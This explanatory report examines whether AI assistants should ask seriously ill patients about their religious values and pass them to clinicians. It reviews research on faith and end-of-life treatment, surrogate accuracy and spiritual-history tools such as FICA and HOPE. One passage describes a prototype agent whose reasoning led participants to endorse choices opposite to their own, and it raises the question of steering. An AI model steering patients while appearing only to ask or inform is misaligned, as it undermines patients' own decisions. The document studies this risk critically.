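# Should AI assistants ask about patients' religious values and convey them to clinicians?

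## What would it mean for an AI assistant to represent a patient's religious values?

Hospitals and researchers have begun to use AI to talk with seriously ill patients about what they want from treatment, and to summarise these conversations for doctors. Many patients' answers depend partly on their faith. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer tells an assistant on a hospital tablet that her treatment is "in God's hands". If her lungs fail overnight, her doctor will have to decide whether to put her on a breathing machine, with little to go on but the assistant's note. She may have meant that she wants to die without one, but she may equally have meant that the doctors should try everything and leave the outcome to God, or that she would rather not discuss it.

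Real patients and relatives use such words in all of these senses. Demirkapu, Van den Block and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 Muslim patients with incurable illness for *Advance care planning among older adults in Belgium with Turkish backgrounds*. An 83-year-old man declined to discuss the subject: "I don't want to decide, life and death are in God's hands." A Catholic patient in Brazil, quoted in *Filling gaps in experiences religious understanding of people living with cancer*, used the same phrase and asked God only for quality of life. A case report on GeriPal, a site for palliative care clinicians, describes a father who said that God would make the final decision about his daughter and therefore wanted both resuscitation and mechanical ventilation for her. Other relatives had died on life support, and he believed God had chosen the time. A patient in *The experience of patients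 with hematological malignancy in their terminal stage*, a study from Jordan, saw healing as being in the hand of Allah and treatment as one way of healing. The phrase can also be a courtesy. According to *Developing and Testing the Feasibility of a Culturally Based Tele-Palliative Care Consult*, community members in the rural southern United States advised doctors to say "it's in God's hands" themselves.

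These statements come from individuals in small studies and one case report, so they show the range of meanings but not how common each one is. The speakers broadly agree about who governs the outcome but differ on what a doctor should do in the meantime, which is what the doctor needs to know.

### Religion, spirituality and treatment

*Spirituality in Serious Illness and Health*, a systematic review in the medical journal JAMA (Balboni, VanderWeele and colleagues, 2022), gives widely used definitions of spirituality and religion. It defines spirituality as the way people seek ultimate meaning, purpose and transcendence, and experience their relationship to themselves, others, nature and the sacred. It defines religion as "the search for significance that occurs within the context of established institutions" that exist to foster spirituality. Spirituality is therefore the wider term, since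 a person can find it in family, work or nature without belonging to a faith. *An EAPC white paper on multi-disciplinary education for spiritual care*, written for the European Association for Palliative Care (Best, Leget and colleagues, 2020), cautions that the patient decides what form their spirituality takes and may never use the word.

Four kinds of fact about a person's religion are easy to confuse. Affiliation is the group the person belongs to, such as Catholic or Sunni Muslim, and hospitals can record it in a single box. Belief is what the person holds to be true, such as that God fixes the hour of death. Practice is what the person does, such as praying, fasting or receiving a sacrament. The fourth kind, called "religious values" here, is what a belief leads the person to want, refuse or weigh when a doctor proposes something. The patient's own understanding determines what these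 values are, even where a cleric of the same faith would disagree.

A patient's religion isn't a safe guide to the treatment they would want. Khashaba, Brett and Warner (2025), in *Cultural and religious influences on shared decision-making in treatment escalation planning*, analysed interviews with 20 British hospital doctors and 11 older patients who had brought up culture or religion unprompted. One junior doctor expected Muslims, Orthodox Christians and very religious Hindus and Jews to want life preserved as far as possible. An Arab woman in the same study, speaking from her faith, believed that doctors owe a patient every effort until there is "no solution", and she did not believe in being kept on a machine after that.

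### The medical setting

Most of the relevant conversations take place in or near palliative care, which WHO's *Palliative care* (2020) describes as an approach that improves the quality of life of patients and families facing life-threatening illness. It covers physical, psychosocial and spiritual problems. A goals-of-care conversation is about what treatment is for. *Use and Meaning of "Goals of Care" in the Healthcare Literature* (Secunda, Wirpsa and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 214 texts and defined goals of care as the overarching aims of a patient's care, which draw on the patient's values and clinical situation and guide decisions about particular treatments. For example, a patient's goal could be to get home to see a grandchild born, and accepting a ventilator for three days is a treatment decision that might serve that goal.

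When a patient can no longer make decisions, a surrogate decides for them, usually a spouse, child or other relative. An advance directive is a legal document that a person completes beforehand. According to MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site, a living will sets out which treatments the person would want, and a durable power of attorney for health care names the surrogate. Clinicians call the wider process of discussing and recording these wishes advance care planning.

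A language model is an AI system trained on text to interpret and produce language. Familiar chatbots run on these models. An AI intermediary is any AI system that conveys a patient's values to a clinician.

### From question to decision

A patient's religious values influence a doctor's order through six steps: someone asks a question, the patient answers, the assistant interprets the answer, the assistant writes a summary, the clinician reads it, and someone decides. A distortion at one step carries into the next, and the doctor can rarely tell where it began.

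How an assistant words its questions affects whether patients mention their religion. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues, 2026) describes ED GOAL-AI, a voice agent that asks older patients in an emergency department about five things: what a good day looks like, how they understand their illness, what matters most to them in future care, whether they have talked with those closest to them, and what would be most important if time became short. None of the questions mentions religion. Asked what matters most, one devout patient may bring up God, while another, just as devout, may take the question to be about pain or family. Asking about religion directly can also cause problems, because the words "spiritual" and "religious" provoke strong negative reactions in some people, according to *SPIRIT* (2026),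 a design framework for spiritual care technology. Clinicians have developed short sets of questions, known as spiritual histories, partly to manage this difficulty.

A patient's answers depend on what she knows and who is listening. Patients' children sat in on 13 of the 15 interviews that Demirkapu and colleagues conducted, and in three cases they had asked the interviewer beforehand not to mention a bad diagnosis or prognosis. One 71-year-old woman had lung cancer, but her family had told her that her illness was a passing effect of COVID-19. Her son interrupted the interview to say that Turks have no particular preferences, since "everything comes from God." But she had told her children that she wanted to go to a nursing home so as not to burden them. Her son, a loving human intermediary, gave a generalization about Turks in place of his mother's own wish.

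Patients may also change their views, so a note that was accurate when written can become outdated. A commentary in CHEST Physician cites a systematic review in which 10 of 25 studies found that most patients had inconsistent end-of-life goals.

The assistant must then interpret the patient's reply, which in a spoken system begins with software that turns speech into text. ED GOAL-AI's designers allowed it up to two clarifying questions when a reply was brief or ambiguous. Whether it would ask one after "it's in God's hands" depends on whether the model treats that reply as ambiguous. The sentence is complete and sounds final, so a system could easily acknowledge it warmly and move on. Doctors can also be tempted to respond to a request for prayer without exploring it. *How Should Clinicians Respond to Requests from Patients to Participate in Prayer?* (Christensen, Cook and Arnold, 2018)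 discusses a patient whose request might reflect religious distress, anxiety about her condition or a wish to feel closer to her physician, and advises finding out which before responding.

A summary has to shorten what a patient said, and choices that look harmless can change the meaning. When the Belgian team translated its interviews from Turkish, it rendered "don't connect me to the machine" as "don't connect me to a ventilator". That is probably right, but the speaker could also have meant a dialysis machine. Hospital records lose more of what patients mean. In earlier work on intensive care notes, Secunda's group found that clinicians wrote "goals of care" to signal a poor prognosis, to describe conflict or to justify limits on treatment, and rarely to convey what the patient valued. An AI system that learns to write notes from such records has poor examples to follow.

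Clinicians then read the summary with their own expectations. The junior doctor in the British study would probably take "in God's hands" as a demand for full treatment, while a doctor from the rural South might pass over it as a pleasantry. Reading about a belief also doesn't reliably lead to a conversation about it. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that when relatives made religious statements in intensive care meetings, very few clinicians asked more about the belief.

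The last step is the decision, which also depends on the prognosis, the law, the family, and sometimes the supply of beds. The doctor may also ask another language model for advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tested how such advice shifts with a patient's stated preferences, though none of its six kinds of preference was religious.

### Four roles for an AI system

How many of these steps an AI system controls depends on its job.

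When a patient consults a public chatbot alone, the chatbot asks the questions and frames the answers, and her clinicians may never learn of the exchange. The chatbot becomes an intermediary only if she shares the result with her doctor. *PreCare* (2025) describes the closest system studied, a set of three AI assistants that help people explore their values before a planning consultation at a clinic. Conversations with a general chatbot don't lead to a scheduled consultation like this. Even if the chatbot influences the patient's thinking, her doctor will see only the conclusions she reaches.

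A hospital agent that interviews patients, such as ED GOAL-AI, chooses the follow-up questions and can produce the record that staff read. Of 55 patients who tried ED GOAL-AI, 49 finished the conversation. Rahman and colleagues measured whether patients found the agent acceptable and felt heard, but not whether clinicians then understood what the patients valued, and a patient can feel heard even if the agent misreports her values.

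Software that summarises conversations or records works only with what other people said or wrote. If the doctor never asked about faith, the transcript contains nothing about it, and the software cannot ask afterwards. The agenda for the National Academies' October 2026 webinar series, *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care*, included what may be "missed or distorted" when AI interprets clinical notes and conversations.

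The fourth role is to predict what a patient who cannot speak would have chosen. Ethicists expect human surrogates to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows the patient's wishes, the surrogate turns to the patient's best interest. A predictive system attempts substituted judgment from data, but *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. If a believer's doctors never wrote down her reasons, the system would have little to work from.

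Human surrogates can be unreliable too. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which surrogates misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. One likely reason is that surrogates are influenced by what they would want for themselves. In a survey of nearly 6,000 people, described in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend that a surrogate choose it for someone else. However, they were judging hypothetical cases, without the stress of a real decision.

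### Faithful conveyance

A reasonable standard for all four roles is faithful conveyance, which means reporting the patient's view so that she would recognise it as her own, with its conditions and doubts intact. A system can fail by omission, leaving out a religious consideration that matters to her. It can fail by flattening, replacing her view with a generic picture of her religious group, as the son in Belgium did. It can also fail by steering, moving her towards or away from a value while appearing only to ask or inform.

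A note reading "Religious; wants everything done" would not represent the woman with cancer unless she had said so. Quoting her exactly is safer, but a quotation alone leaves a doctor to work out what she meant, perhaps in minutes. A better note would quote her, add what she said when the assistant asked how her words applied to a breathing machine, and identify what she left undecided. If she declined to decide, the note should record that. For the 83-year-old in Belgium, declining to decide was itself the religious position, because he would not take that responsibility away from God. A system that required a yes or a no would have misreported him.

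Whether a patient recognises a report as her own view is a good but incomplete test of its faithfulness. Sim and colleagues had 15 people train a prototype agent to make resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios, for a total of 75 decisions. Participants endorsed the agent's recommendation in 65 cases. In nine of those, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant came to agree with it. The researchers suggest that the agent's reasoning helped participants reflect. That may be so, but an observer would find it hard to tell reflection from steering, because either way the person ends up recognising the view as her own. Faithfulness therefore depends on how she came to hold the view as well as on her agreement with the final wording. In the predictive role, the patient can no longer read the report, so she cannot agree to the wording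 either.

Conveying a patient's values faithfully also leaves open whether to ask about them at all and whether to pass on the answer, which are separate decisions. A nurse in *Opportunities and challenges for advance care planning in strongly religious family-centric societies*, a study of Indonesian cancer care, recalled patients and families who objected that planning for the end of life meant "acting before God acts". For them, even asking is inappropriate. A patient who is willing to answer may still tell an assistant something she does not want in her chart, or does not want her son to read there.

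A doctor can understand a patient's religious request and still refuse it or offer a compromise. Smith, in *Some patients believe God wants them to suffer. How to respond*, written for the American Medical Association, discusses when doctors should accommodate patients who refuse treatment because of that belief. One of the British doctors described attempting resuscitation for a couple of cycles and then stopping, as a compromise with patients whose religious views conflicted with the medical plan. Whether that is kindness or a charade is a question for medical ethics, and a more accurate note from the assistant would not answer it.

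## How do religious beliefs affect treatment decisions, and do clinicians hear about them?

Two patients may both object on religious grounds to doctors switching off a ventilator but need different conversations. One believes that stopping life support is killing, and a priest might reassure her that her church allows doctors to stop a burdensome treatment. The other expects God to heal her if the doctors keep her alive for another week, so the same reassurance would not address her reason for objecting.

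### From belief to decision

Many believers hold that life is a gift from God and that people have no right to cut it short. Some conclude that doctors must use every means to prolong it, while others conclude only that nobody may act to end it. In *No Easy Talk*, a study of end-of-life conversations with patients from diverse ethnic backgrounds, doctors described religious taboos against withholding or withdrawing intensive treatment. Some of their patients had refused to plan ahead, as had the Indonesian families who objected to "acting before God acts".

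Hope for a miracle affects treatment decisions mainly by leading families to ask for more time. A family may understand the prognosis and still want another week of treatment so that God can act. Some families in *No Easy Talk* were praying for a miracle and would not discuss the end of life even when death was close. Hope can also change how a patient talks about her illness. One participant in *It doesn’t exist…*, a study of patients and caregivers from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds, reproached herself for saying "cancer" because she thought the word would anger God. She introduced bad news about her condition with "according to the report" instead. An interviewer could easily mistake this for confusion about the diagnosis. People also mean several things by "miracle", and only some of them call for more treatment.

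Other patients find a purpose in their illness. The Brazilian patients in *Filling gaps in experiences religious understanding of people living with cancer* believed that nothing in their lives, even tragedy, was in vain, and they left the outcome to God. A patient who sees pain as a test might accept less relief than her doctor advises, and one who has left the outcome to God might stop chemotherapy without distress. Some families in *No Easy Talk* were reluctant to do anything that could change the timing of a death because they believed that the circumstances of a death affect the person's afterlife.

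Jehovah's Witnesses read the Bible's instructions to abstain from blood as forbidding transfusions of whole blood, red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma. A Witness who refuses a transfusion usually wants to live and will accept almost any other treatment. The religion lets each member decide whether to accept smaller blood products, such as albumin and clotting factors, and some procedures that return a patient's own blood during surgery. A surgeon needs to know which of these the patient accepts, and "Jehovah's Witness, no blood" leaves that out.

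Families and doctors can disagree about whether a patient with brain death is dead. In most countries, doctors can declare a person dead when the brain has irreversibly stopped working, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. Some Orthodox Jews and some Muslims believe that a person whose heart is beating is alive, while others in the same faiths accept the medical definition. A family that rejects this definition will see switching off the ventilator as ending a life. New Jersey law forbids doctors to declare death on this basis if they have reason to believe, from the medical record or the family, that doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs.

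Some patients let a religious authority decide their treatment, or want that authority's advice before they decide. In *Spiritual beliefs and preferences among patients with multiple myeloma* (Cain, Ware-Ivy and colleagues, 2026), 46 of 176 surveyed patients with this blood cancer (26%) had consulted a spiritual adviser about treatment. A patient who says she will do whatever her rabbi advises has expressed a religious value without choosing a treatment, and the most useful thing to record may be the rabbi's phone number.

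Religious beliefs seldom led people to refuse treatment in Cain's survey. About 40% of respondents saw a spiritual or divine meaning in their diagnosis, but only three had delayed or declined treatment because of their beliefs, and only one had a spiritual concern about blood transfusion. Most respondents were white American Christians, and the researchers recruited them through one university's patients and the social network X, so a hospital serving other communities might see more refusals.

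### How much Christians differ

Most patients in the American studies are Christian, but Christians disagree about what their faith teaches and how far it should direct their care. Catholic teaching allows a patient to refuse treatment that is burdensome or out of proportion to its likely benefit. Some Catholics still want every available treatment, while others do not, like a Brazilian patient who asked God only for quality of life. *Jesus Practiced Advance Care Planning* argues from the Bible that Christians should plan for the end of life. Its author took up the subject after reading that cancer patients who relied heavily on religion, most of them Christian, were less likely to have made such plans.

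Others may not base the decision on their church's views. A Presbyterian interviewed in a Sydney hospital for *Australian Patient Preferences for the Introduction of Spirituality into their Healthcare Journey* (Best, Jones and colleagues, 2022) said they "wouldn't necessarily be making decisions based on a Presbyterian view".

### Do religious patients receive more intensive treatment?

The best-known evidence linking religion to treatment near death comes from *Religious coping and use of intensive life-prolonging care near death* (Phelps, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2009), the study that prompted the article on Jesus. It followed 345 Americans with advanced cancer until they died, a median of 122 days after their first interview. A questionnaire called the Brief RCOPE measured how much each patient relied on religion to cope with the illness. In the last week of life, 13.6% of patients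 with a high level of religious coping received mechanical ventilation or resuscitation, compared with 4.2% of those with a low level.

After adjustment for age and race, the odds of having the treatment were 2.9 times as high for patients with high religious coping as for those with low. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.14 to 7.35, so the true difference could be slight or very large. The interval is wide because few patients had the treatment. Based on the percentages, they numbered roughly 24 with high religious coping and 7 with low. About six in seven patients with high religious coping died without ventilation or resuscitation, so a doctor who expected one of them to have it would usually have been wrong.

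The odds ratio stayed at 2.9 when Phelps's team also adjusted for whether patients had said they wanted heroic measures, whether they acknowledged that they were dying, and whether they had made plans such as a living will. The Harvard Gazette's *Link found between religious belief, intensive medical care at end of life* (2009) interpreted the findings to mean that religious patients ask for more treatment and doctors agree, but if patients' stated wishes had been driving their treatment, adjusting for those wishes should have weakened the link. Some patients may have changed their minds in the months between the interview and their death, the interview may have measured their wishes poorly, or relatives may have made the final decision. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

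It also cannot identify which belief is responsible. Brothers (2009), in *Coping with Religious Coping*, pointed out that the questionnaire identifies people who speak of God when they describe coping with illness, but not what religion means to them. Religious coping might simply be a marker for belief in God, which comes with other moral views and expectations. Phelps's team acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of coping from the effects of hoping for a miracle, believing that only God knows when a person will die, or placing a high moral value on prolonging life. A doctor would need to respond to each of these differently.

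Brothers also examined the assumption that intensive treatment was a bad outcome. Phelps's team suggested it might be, because earlier research had linked it with a poor quality of death and harder bereavement. But those judgments came from caregivers looking back, and a patient who had asked for the ventilator as a matter of conscience might have disagreed. Brothers concluded that doctors should learn at the bedside what a particular patient needs, and should not leave all such conversations to chaplains.

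*Spirituality and Religiosity in End-of-Life Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* (Apostolakis, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, screened 520 records and included eight studies. It draws the broader conclusion that greater religiosity was "consistently associated" with a stronger preference for aggressive treatment. But its table lists only two studies in support, and both measured the treatment people received, not what they preferred.

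One of the two, a 2013 study led by Tracy Balboni, followed 343 patients with advanced cancer. Those with strong support from a religious community used hospice less and died in intensive care more often. The study belongs to the same research project as Phelps's, so it adds little independent evidence. The other study covered 5,021 intensive care patients aged 80 or over in 21 European countries. Doctors withheld or withdrew treatment less often in the more religious countries. Since the researchers measured religiosity by country, they could not tell whether the religious patients were the ones who received more treatment.

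Four of the other studies surveyed clinicians, with mixed results. In the United States, doctors who were more religious were more likely to see withdrawing treatment as ethically problematic, but religion made no difference to whether they would follow a patient's wishes. In Greece, doctors and nurses who were more religious were less willing to withdraw life support, especially ventilation. Portuguese doctors used similar criteria whether or not they were religious, though the non-religious ones involved families more. Across 16 Asian countries, non-religious doctors were less likely to implement do-not-resuscitate orders, the opposite of what we would expect if religious doctors simply treated patients more aggressively.

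In interviews with 46 American surrogates, belief in divine control led some to delay withdrawing treatment and helped others accept a death. A comparison of European intensive care units in two periods found that the religious affiliation of patients and doctors did not fully explain changes in practice.

Apostolakis and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The studies measured religion in such different ways, from national averages to personal coping, that the reviewers could not pool the results. Most studies relied on self-reports, and the review covered only publications in English. The reviewers recommend exploring a patient's beliefs directly instead of inferring them from affiliation, and the evidence supports that advice better than it supports the word "consistently".

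### Do patients want clinicians to ask?

Estimates of the proportion of patients who favour being asked about their beliefs range from under 40% to nearly 100%, largely because researchers have asked different questions. Best and colleagues showed 897 hospital patients in Sydney 14 statements, including "My beliefs influence my healthcare decision-making", and asked whether they would be happy for staff to ask them to respond. Between 94% and 99.8% said yes, depending on the statement. But patients who are happy to answer a question don't necessarily want to be asked it.

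For *Patient desire for spiritual assessment is unmet*, Fuchs, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) asked 141 primary care patients in Colorado how important it was that the people caring for them knew about their beliefs. In Denver 62% said it was "not important", as did 51% in a rural county. The researchers counted everyone else as wanting spiritual assessment, including people who thought it "a little important". Only 20% in Denver and 16% in the rural county chose "important" or "very important". More than nine in ten patients described themselves as religious, spiritual or both, so many of them evidently did not think it important for their clinicians to know about their beliefs.

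Patients care more whether doctors ask about their spiritual beliefs when they imagine being seriously ill. *Discussing Spirituality With Patients*, an Ohio survey of 921 adults by McCord, Gilchrist and colleagues, found that 83% wanted doctors to ask in at least some circumstances, and 77% wanted it in a life-threatening illness. The cancer patients in *Spiritual needs and quality of life of cancer patients* were less interested. About 63% of those in palliative treatment wanted the healthcare team to talk about spirituality or religion, compared with 47% of those whom doctors hoped to cure, though this difference could be due to chance. Across both groups, 82 patients wanted the conversation and 64 did not.

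One of the oldest surveys is the most relevant to an AI intermediary. *Patients Preferences about Prayer Inquiry* (1999) describes a questionnaire that John Ehman and colleagues gave to 177 outpatients at an American lung clinic in 1997. It asked for their views on doctors asking whether a patient has spiritual or religious beliefs that would influence medical decisions in grave illness. According to Beliefnet's *Hey Doc Ask Me What I Believe* (2000), 94% of those with such beliefs thought doctors should ask, and 66% of all respondents said being asked would strengthen their trust in the doctor. The clinic drew mostly white, Christian patients, and American religion has changed since then, but the result suggests that patients respond well when a doctor explains how the question relates to their treatment.

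Wanting a doctor to take faith into account is also different from wanting spiritual care. In the myeloma survey, 80% of respondents thought clinicians should consider religious or spiritual factors when presenting treatment options, but only 42% wanted spiritual services or resources. Some people prefer not to discuss religion unless it is relevant. *Preferences for Religious and Spiritual Discussion in Saudi Psychiatric Care* (Bogari, Maddah and Mamdouh, 2026) surveyed 202 psychiatric outpatients in Mecca. About 39% preferred their psychiatrist to raise religion, and another 44% were open to it if it was clinically relevant.

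The Sydney researchers interviewed 41 of their patients and heard several reasons for reluctance to discuss their beliefs. Some thought religion had nothing to do with medical care, and a few feared that someone would try to convert them. One patient took "at peace" to mean dead. Others objected to talking about something so private with only a curtain between them and the next bed. One would not open up to staff "because it goes in reports. It gets typed up and everybody knows." Another knew how their beliefs would affect treatment decisions but did not want to advertise them.

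Patients also disagree about who should ask. A second paper on the Sydney survey, *Australian Patient Preferences for Discussing Spiritual Issues in the Hospital Setting* (Best, Jones and colleagues, 2023), reports that 33% preferred a spiritual carer (the Australian term for a chaplain), 22% a doctor and fewer than 2% a nurse. Another third answered "other", many because they would rather talk to family or friends or because the person's character mattered more than their job. All but one of the hospitals belonged to Catholic organisations, which may have made the question and the chaplains more familiar. The survey took place in 2019 and did not offer software as a choice.

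### How often the subject comes up

Clinicians ask far less often than patients would accept. More than 97% of the patients in Fuchs and colleagues' survey said they had rarely or never been asked about their beliefs at a clinic or hospital in the past year, as did more than 91% of those who had made five or more visits. Only 19% of the myeloma patients had ever discussed their spiritual beliefs with their care team.

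More than nine in ten American doctors surveyed thought it appropriate to discuss religion if the patient brought it up, according to UChicago Medicine's *Physician approaches to patient spirituality vary according to doctors' religious characteristics* (2006). Only half ever asked about it themselves, even occasionally, so religion can go undiscussed when the patient is also waiting for the doctor to raise it.

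Conversations about spiritual matters don't always involve the patients who want them. HealthDay's *Spiritual Talks May Boost Patients View of Hospital Care* describes a Chicago study in which half of the hospital patients who wanted such a conversation never had one, while one in four of those who didn't want one had one anyway. Of the patients who talked to someone, 61% spoke with a chaplain and only 8% with a doctor, so a patient may discuss their beliefs in the hospital without the person who prescribes treatment hearing about them.

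In intensive care, relatives usually speak for the patient. *Health Care Professionals' Responses to Religious or Spiritual Statements* (Ernecoff, Curlin and colleagues, 2015) analysed recordings of 249 meetings between clinicians and families in American intensive care units. About 78% of the surrogates said that religion or spirituality was fairly or very important in their lives. The subject came up in only 40 of the meetings (16%), and surrogates raised it first in 26 of those.

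Clinicians most often turned the conversation back to medical matters or offered to involve a chaplain or the family's own religious community. Many also expressed sympathy or acknowledged what the relative had said. They tried to find out more about the belief in only eight meetings. Offering a chaplain is kind and often right, but a doctor who does only that won't know whether "we're praying for a miracle" means that the family wants treatment to continue. The recordings don't include conversations in corridors or at the bedside, so some of these doctors may have learned more than the transcripts suggest.

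*Physicians’ Religious Topic Avoidance during Clinical Interactions* suggests that some doctors avoid discussing religion because they think they don't share the family's beliefs, or because they don't want to disclose their own.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

If nobody has asked the patient, doctors depend on what her relatives think she would want. Researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' choices by describing an imagined illness to a patient, asking which treatments she would accept, and separately asking her surrogate to predict her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing between yes and no.

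Relatives might do worse in a real emergency. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, note that surrogates in the studies did not have to reason through grief and exhaustion. Several studies found doctors less accurate than relatives. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 synthesis, found median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. Relatives' accuracy has therefore changed little, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

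The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's choices better after talking with her about them. The 2006 review found that surrogates were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them herself or discussed her preferences with them. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussion appears only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Two older studies in the dementia review were more encouraging. In one, from 1994, prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In the other, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted her choices better than those who had not. An assistant might similarly help families by letting them hear the patient's own explanation.

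The 1994 study also had one of the few results on religion, which was that surrogates were 34% more accurate, on average, where there was no churchgoing. The study included only 50 pairs and is more than thirty years old, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, relatives could plausibly misjudge a churchgoer by assuming that she agrees with her church.

Average accuracy can also hide failures with unusual patients. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates predicted with 96% accuracy whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. A surrogate who knew nothing about the patient could have scored as well by saying yes, because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Five of the 200 patients would have refused it, and only one of their surrogates predicted this. Across all the scenarios, agreement was 76.5%, but it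 was little better than chance after adjusting for how common each answer was. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood is like those five patients, because most people accept blood.

Surrogates also struggle to judge patients' goals beyond a single treatment. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study of African American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed on the goals of end-of-life care. Religious values are often more like goals than like a yes or no to a procedure, so the 68% figure may overstate how well relatives would convey them.

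### What an AI intermediary has to improve on

The right human comparison for an AI assistant depends on its job. An assistant that interviews patients should be compared with ordinary care, in which most patients are never asked about religion and clinicians rarely follow up when families mention it. It should also be compared with a chaplain who has time to talk, because a hospital could spend the money on chaplains instead.

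Software that writes or summarises notes should be compared with existing records, which are poor. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which the orders in patients' charts agreed with their expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. Some of that disagreement probably arose because nobody had asked the patients or because they had changed their minds, so better summaries alone would not remove it.

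A system that predicts what patients would choose when they cannot speak for themselves should be at least as accurate as relatives, who are right 68% to 71% of the time, but a good average would not be enough. In 2007 Shalowitz's team found that a crude rule based on what most Americans want matched relatives' accuracy in the same scenarios, though it used no information about the patient's faith. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for people whose religion leads them to an uncommon choice.

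An assistant could beat the low standard set by clinicians and still be unsafe. When nobody has asked about a patient's faith, a careful doctor knows she lacks that information and may ask the family or call a chaplain. If she has a fluent but mistaken note from an assistant, she might not ask. None of the human studies tested whether patients would recognise a clinician's account of their religious values as their own. Researchers could test this by showing patients two unlabelled accounts of the same conversation, one by a clinician and one by an assistant, and asking them to correct both.

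## How do clinicians and chaplains ask about religion now?

Since the 1990s, clinicians have had published sets of questions for asking about a patient's faith. Specialists distinguish three levels of inquiry, which differ in depth and in who carries them out.

Spiritual screening is a quick check for distress. A nurse might ask a new patient, "Would you like to see a chaplain?" and call one at once if the answer suggests a crisis. In a spiritual history, the clinician asks more broadly what the patient believes, what gives her life meaning and how this might affect her care. Borneman (2014), in *Spiritual Assessment in a Patient With Lung Cancer*, says anyone responsible for the treatment plan may take a spiritual history.

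A full spiritual assessment is a chaplain's job. Board-certified American chaplains have a graduate degree and at least 1,600 hours of clinical pastoral education. Borneman describes their assessment as a deeper conversation that depends on the chaplain's perception and follows no set questions. The European white paper by Best and colleagues lists structured models for chaplains, such as the PC-7, which covers the unmet spiritual concerns of patients near death. Chaplains may not use these models much. *Evaluation of the HOPE spiritual assessment model* (Sleeth, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch survey of 82 spiritual carers in which almost none used a structured tool and most preferred to work from the patient's own story.

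This division of labour isn't possible where there is no chaplain. A family doctor may have to take the history, judge what the patient needs and change the treatment herself, for instance by adjusting a diabetic patient's insulin during Ramadan. Authors also use the terms loosely. FICA is one of the best-known spiritual histories, but its official guide has "spiritual assessment" in its subtitle.

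### FICA, question by question

In 1996, the American doctor Christina Puchalski and colleagues developed FICA, a tool for asking patients about their spirituality. The letters stand for faith, importance, community and address in care. *The ©FICA Spiritual History Tool* (Puchalski, 2021) suggests questions for each.

Under F, the clinician asks whether the patient considers herself spiritual and whether she has beliefs, practices or values that help her cope. The clinician also asks what gives her life meaning, even if she has said she isn't spiritual.

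Under I, the clinician asks how important spirituality is to the patient and whether it has influenced how she looks after her health. The clinician then asks, "Does your spirituality affect your healthcare decision making?" Puchalski notes that the answer may help with treatment plans and advance directives. But this is worded as a yes-or-no question. The woman who said her treatment was "in God's hands" could truthfully answer yes, and her doctor still wouldn't know whether she wanted a breathing machine. The clinician has to follow up by asking how spirituality affects the patient's decisions and which treatments it concerns, and the guide offers no wording for that.

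In an older version of the "I" (importance) section of the FICA spiritual history tool, the clinician also asks a patient whose beliefs might influence her decisions whether she is willing to share them with the healthcare team. *Taking a spiritual history in the oral oncology setting* (Santos-Silva, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this question from a 2014 article, but Puchalski's 2021 guide leaves it out. An AI assistant that writes notes would need to ask it.

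Under C, the clinician asks whether the patient belongs to a spiritual community and whether it supports her. A patient who does whatever her rabbi advises might mention him here, but none of the suggested questions is about whom she consults on treatment. Under A, the clinician asks how she would like "me, as your healthcare provider, to address spiritual issues". In newer versions, A also covers the clinician's assessment and plan, which might include a referral to a chaplain.

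Borneman illustrates the four letters with the example of Mr. G., an 82-year-old with advanced lung cancer who called himself a nonpracticing Catholic. A practitioner asked him about his life before he came to the United States. He said he had spent more than a year in a concentration camp as a child, where he watched his grandfather die beside him, and had seen too much to believe God would be involved. He didn't know whether he believed in an afterlife. His family gave his life meaning, and he didn't want to be a burden to them.

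Borneman points out that a clinician who asked Mr. G. only whether he belonged to a faith community would not have learned about the concentration camp. A clinician who read out FICA's questions might not have either. Mr. G. told his story because the practitioner invited him to tell all of it. Borneman then uses FICA's letters to sort what he said and to suggest what to ask next, including whether his ambivalence about religion affected how he cared for himself. The article doesn't report an answer, so even this worked example doesn't connect belief to treatment.

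### HOPE and SPIRIT

HOPE starts with questions that are less directly about religion. Gowri Anandarajah developed it to train family doctors and published it in 2001. Under H, the clinician asks about sources of hope, comfort and strength, for example, "What do you hold on to during difficult times?" The clinician may then remark that some people find strength in religious or spiritual beliefs, and ask whether the patient does. If she says no, the clinician can ask whether she ever did, and what changed. Her answer may reveal that she has lost her faith or that her church has hurt her. O stands for organised religion, P for personal spirituality and practices, and E for effects on medical care and end-of-life issues.

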